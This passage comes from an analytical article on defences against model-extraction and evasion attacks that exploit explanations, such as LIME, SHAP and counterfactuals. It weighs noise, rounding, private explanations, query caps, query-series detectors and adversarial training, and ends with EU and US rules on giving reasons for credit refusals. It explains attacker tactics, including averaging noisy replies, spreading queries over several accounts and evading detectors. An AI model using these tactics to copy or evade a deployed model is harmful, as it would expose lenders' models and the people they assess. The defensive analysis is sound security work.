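| Rounded confidence values | Argued | No effect, because the attack does not use them |

To set the strength of the noise on the edges, they removed some of the training records and measured the largest change in each edge. They then drew noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, and scaled it to that change. They set the privacy parameter ε to 1, where a smaller ε adds more noise.

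Fixed noise probably fails because the edges only have to be roughly right. Removing 1,000 of the 1,275 training records would typically move a quartile by two or three percentile points. The edges that Magara and colleagues computed from only 17 inputs were much rougher and still worked nearly as well for most of the crop models.

Redrawn noise helps the attacker because it spreads the queries over more values. In the earlier example with a true debt limit of 14,500, queries at the bin edges of 8,000 and 15,000 left the copy's limit at 11,500. Fixed noise might move the edges to 8,700 and 15,600, which would put the copy's limit at 12,150, still 2,350 too low.

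If the service redraws the noise for each reply, the upper edge might be 16,200 in one reply, 13,900 in the next and 14,700 in a third. The attacker queries near these values and finds that the lender approves 13,900 and refuses 14,700. The copy's limit is now 14,300, only 200 below the true one. Because of the noise, AUTOLYCUS sends queries between the edges that it would not otherwise send.

Stronger noise damages the explanation before it reliably stops the attack. Suppose an applicant owes 18,000 and the correct interval is 15,000 to 22,000. With independent Laplace noise on both ends, the chances of a nonsensical reply are:

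| Average error at each end | Interval excludes her own debt | Lower end is above upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 3,500 | 34% | 14% |
| 7,000 | 52% | 28% |

The attacker can still query at a wrong edge and get a correct label for that input, but the applicant has only the interval, so a wrong one misinforms her. Oksuz and colleagues report that lower values of ε produced mathematically impossible boundaries. They acknowledge that enough noise could prevent extraction, but conclude that it would harm the explanations more than the attack.

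### Noise on the scores

Oksuz and colleagues argue that adding noise to SHAP scores would mostly swap features ranked close to the attacker's cut-off, and that more queries would reduce this effect. The later comparison with random features indirectly supports their argument, since a slightly scrambled ranking is unlikely to do worse than a random one.

The argument does not apply to evasion attacks that use the sign or size of each score. An image attack that follows a gradient explanation needs the explanation's direction. If the service adds random noise r times as long as the explanation, the cosine between the result and the original falls to about 1 / √(1 + r²), which is 0.71 for noise of equal length. On a 224 by 224 image, an attacker using 100 random probes and no explanation gets a cosine of about 0.03. The noise would have to be 33 times as long as the explanation to lower the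 cosine that far. If the service adds fresh noise to each reply, the attacker can also average several replies for the same image to reduce the noise.

Targeted changes to an explanation have not worked much better. Oksuz and colleagues' review cites a test by Yan and colleagues of an extraction attack, which trains a copy of the model to match its explanations as well as its answers. Perturbing the explanations changed the attack's accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and by 0.65 points on CIFAR-10.

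### Rounding the confidence values

Rounding is aimed at attacks that calculate with exact probabilities. AUTOLYCUS uses only labels and explanations, so the claim that rounding does not affect it follows from its design, though it is untested.

The effect of rounding on equation solving depends on how coarse the rounding is. In the earlier example, the attacker recovered a logistic regression from three refusal probabilities: 0.269, 0.5 and 0.119. For an applicant with a 50-month-old account, the true debt limit is 40,000. If the lender rounds the probabilities to two decimals, the attacker calculates a limit of 40,100. If the lender rounds to one decimal, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, and the attacker calculates 51,900. The attacker could reduce this error with more queries.

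Coarse rounding also hides small improvements from an evasion attacker. If a change raises the probability of approval from 0.38 to 0.41, the attacker sees 0.4 both times. The attacker's access is then somewhere between score access and hard-label access. But an explanation computed from the unrounded scores could still reveal the difference.

### Private explanations

Some noise is meant instead to protect the people whose records the service uses. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, show that explanations can reveal whether someone's record was in the training data. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, tried such attacks on seven explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals, and found all of them vulnerable. Four also let the attacker recover training records.

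Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, limit how much an explanation can depend on any one record. Their method fits a local linear model to a set of real records labelled by the target model, called the explanation dataset. For any two such datasets X and X′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible explanations, it guarantees

P(explanation in S | X) ≤ e^ε · P(explanation in S | X′) + δ

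The method fits the local model by gradient descent. It limits the weight of each record, so that no single one can move the gradient far, and adds random noise to the gradient at every step. With ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11, apart from δ.

The privacy loss adds up over many explanations, so Patel and colleagues reuse earlier ones. If a new input is close enough to one the service has already explained from scratch, the service returns the old explanation without further privacy loss. Otherwise, it may start the fitting from an earlier explanation that already works well for the new input. In the experiments, the version that used the fewest steps averaged 28 for film reviews and 43 for census records, out of a maximum of 300.

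Private explanations can be of high quality if the dataset is large. In an experiment on almost nine million film reviews, with ε = 0.1, they shared an average of 3.9 of their top five words with LIME's explanations. The required noise is inversely proportional to the number of records, so with the same settings, a dataset the size of the crop training set would need about 7,000 times as much noise.

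The privacy guarantee does not cover the model's decision boundary. If a lender refuses everyone with a debt above 40,000, removing one customer's record hardly changes that rule, so an explanation can reveal the rule and still satisfy the guarantee. Because of the overlap with LIME, an attacker who replaces the top-ranked words would also keep most of the guidance. Patel and colleagues say that model reconstruction is not the focus of their paper.

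Their main guarantee is for the explanation dataset. They also prove one for the training data, but it weakens in proportion to the size of the explanation dataset. If the developer trained the model itself with differential privacy, explanations computed from it without other private data keep that protection for the training records.

According to the review by Oksuz and colleagues, Ezzeddine and colleagues added differential privacy to a counterfactual generator, which reduced agreement between the extracted and target models towards the level of attacks without counterfactuals. This protection against extraction was shown experimentally, and the formal guarantee still covers only data. An attacker could also compute explanations without the generator.

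### Query caps

A cap on queries limits every attack, but a fixed cap does not separate dangerous attacks from harmless use. A cap of 100 queries would stop path-finding on a large decision tree, but not equation solving on a small logistic regression or LimeAttack on short texts.

An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. Ten accounts with 100 queries each provide the 1,000 queries used in most of the AUTOLYCUS experiments. A cap on queries per account is therefore more useful to a lender that checks each applicant's identity than to a service that anyone can join with an email address. Oksuz and colleagues expect query budgets to slow extraction but not prevent it.

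### Detecting series of similar queries

PRADA, proposed by Juuti and colleagues, checks each customer's queries for unusual patterns. It measures the distance from each new input to the nearest earlier input that received the same class. For ordinary inputs, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Extraction attacks often generate inputs by fixed steps, which distorts the curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distortion is large enough.

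Blacklight, published in 2022, looks for the near-identical images that an evasion attacker sends while refining a perturbation. It cuts each image into short overlapping segments, turns them into hashes (short codes computed from the pixel values) and keeps a few of them as the image's fingerprint. Two images that share many hashes are probably versions of the same picture. The service can compare fingerprints across all its customers, so using several accounts does not hide the attack.

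Both methods depend on the attack looking different from normal use. An attacker can make the queries less regular or less similar, though this usually makes the search less efficient. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that adaptive attacks can defeat detectors of this kind, including Blacklight. In their 2026 review, Oksuz and colleagues class the evidence that query budgets and PRADA work against explanation-based attacks as partial or indirect. They point out that extraction with few counterfactual queries can resemble ordinary use, and that PRADA is vulnerable to attackers who use several identities.

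If the service returns explanations, the attacker may need fewer suspicious queries, which can make the attack harder to detect. If the attacker has to compute LIME for an image or a text, the masked copies all come from one input and should be easy to recognise as a series. Tabular LIME is harder to spot because the default sampling changes most of the fields at once, so the copies look like unrelated applications. Some may still stand out because their combinations of values are unrealistic.

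Honest applicants can also trigger a detector. Someone who learns that her debt was too high may try the same application with a lower debt, then with an older account. The service gives her the explanation so that she can do this, but AUTOLYCUS searches the same way. Blocking every series of similar applications would make the explanation less useful to her.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training tries to make the altered inputs fail even if the attacker finds the most influential features. During training, the developer searches for the permitted change that most increases the model's error on each example, then adjusts the model to classify the changed input correctly:

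min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the change, y for the correct class and L for the error. The defence protects only against the kinds of change the developer allowed during training. In Garcia and colleagues' authentication experiment, for example, training on noise images stopped the noise attack but not every LIME-guided attack.

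The developer of a loan model also has to decide which changes should alter its output. Swapping a word for its synonym should not change how a model classifies a film review, but paying off a debt should change a loan decision. The model cannot distinguish an applicant who has reduced their debt from one who falsely reports a lower debt if both produce the same record. Checking the debt against a credit register would help more than training the model to ignore debt.

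Adversarial training also does little against extraction. The attacker still receives correct labels from the target model and can train a copy on them, although the model's new decision boundary may be easier or harder to learn.

### The duty to give reasons

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) applies to decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person is entitled to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention numerical feature scores.

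Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is separate from those duties but covers only high-risk systems, so a lender might argue that the article has no practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply.

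What an explanation should contain is also open to dispute. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for disclosure of the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* criticises how responsibility is divided between developer and user. A lender that bought its model may have to give an explanation that only the vendor can fully provide.

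European lenders cannot wait for the AI Act, however, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to an explanation of specific automated decisions. Radtke draws this conclusion in *Right to explanation* from the Court of Justice's ruling in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025, the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

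The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can help an extraction attacker more than a feature ranking does. A company that wants to withhold an explanation as a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

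In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. A lender can therefore cite "length of residence" without giving a threshold or saying whether the applicant's residence was too short or too long.

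If the lender used a credit score from a consumer report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the notice to give the score and generally up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. The applicant therefore gets the score and a ranking of the factors, but no number for each factor.

None of these laws generally requires disclosure of LIME coefficients or SHAP values, although a lender may use them internally to choose its reasons. The reasons alone can help an attacker. If the three fields that have to change together are among the four listed in a US notice, the attacker has only four combinations of fields to try. With five new values per field, that is up to 500 inputs.

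These rights belong to people affected by actual decisions, and they do not require a lender to explain every hypothetical application sent to its model. The lender can give reasons once, after a real refusal, to an applicant whose identity it has checked. An attacker would then need a new application for each explanation, which would make a search like AUTOLYCUS slow and conspicuous. But honest applicants would lose the chance to test several changes before applying again.
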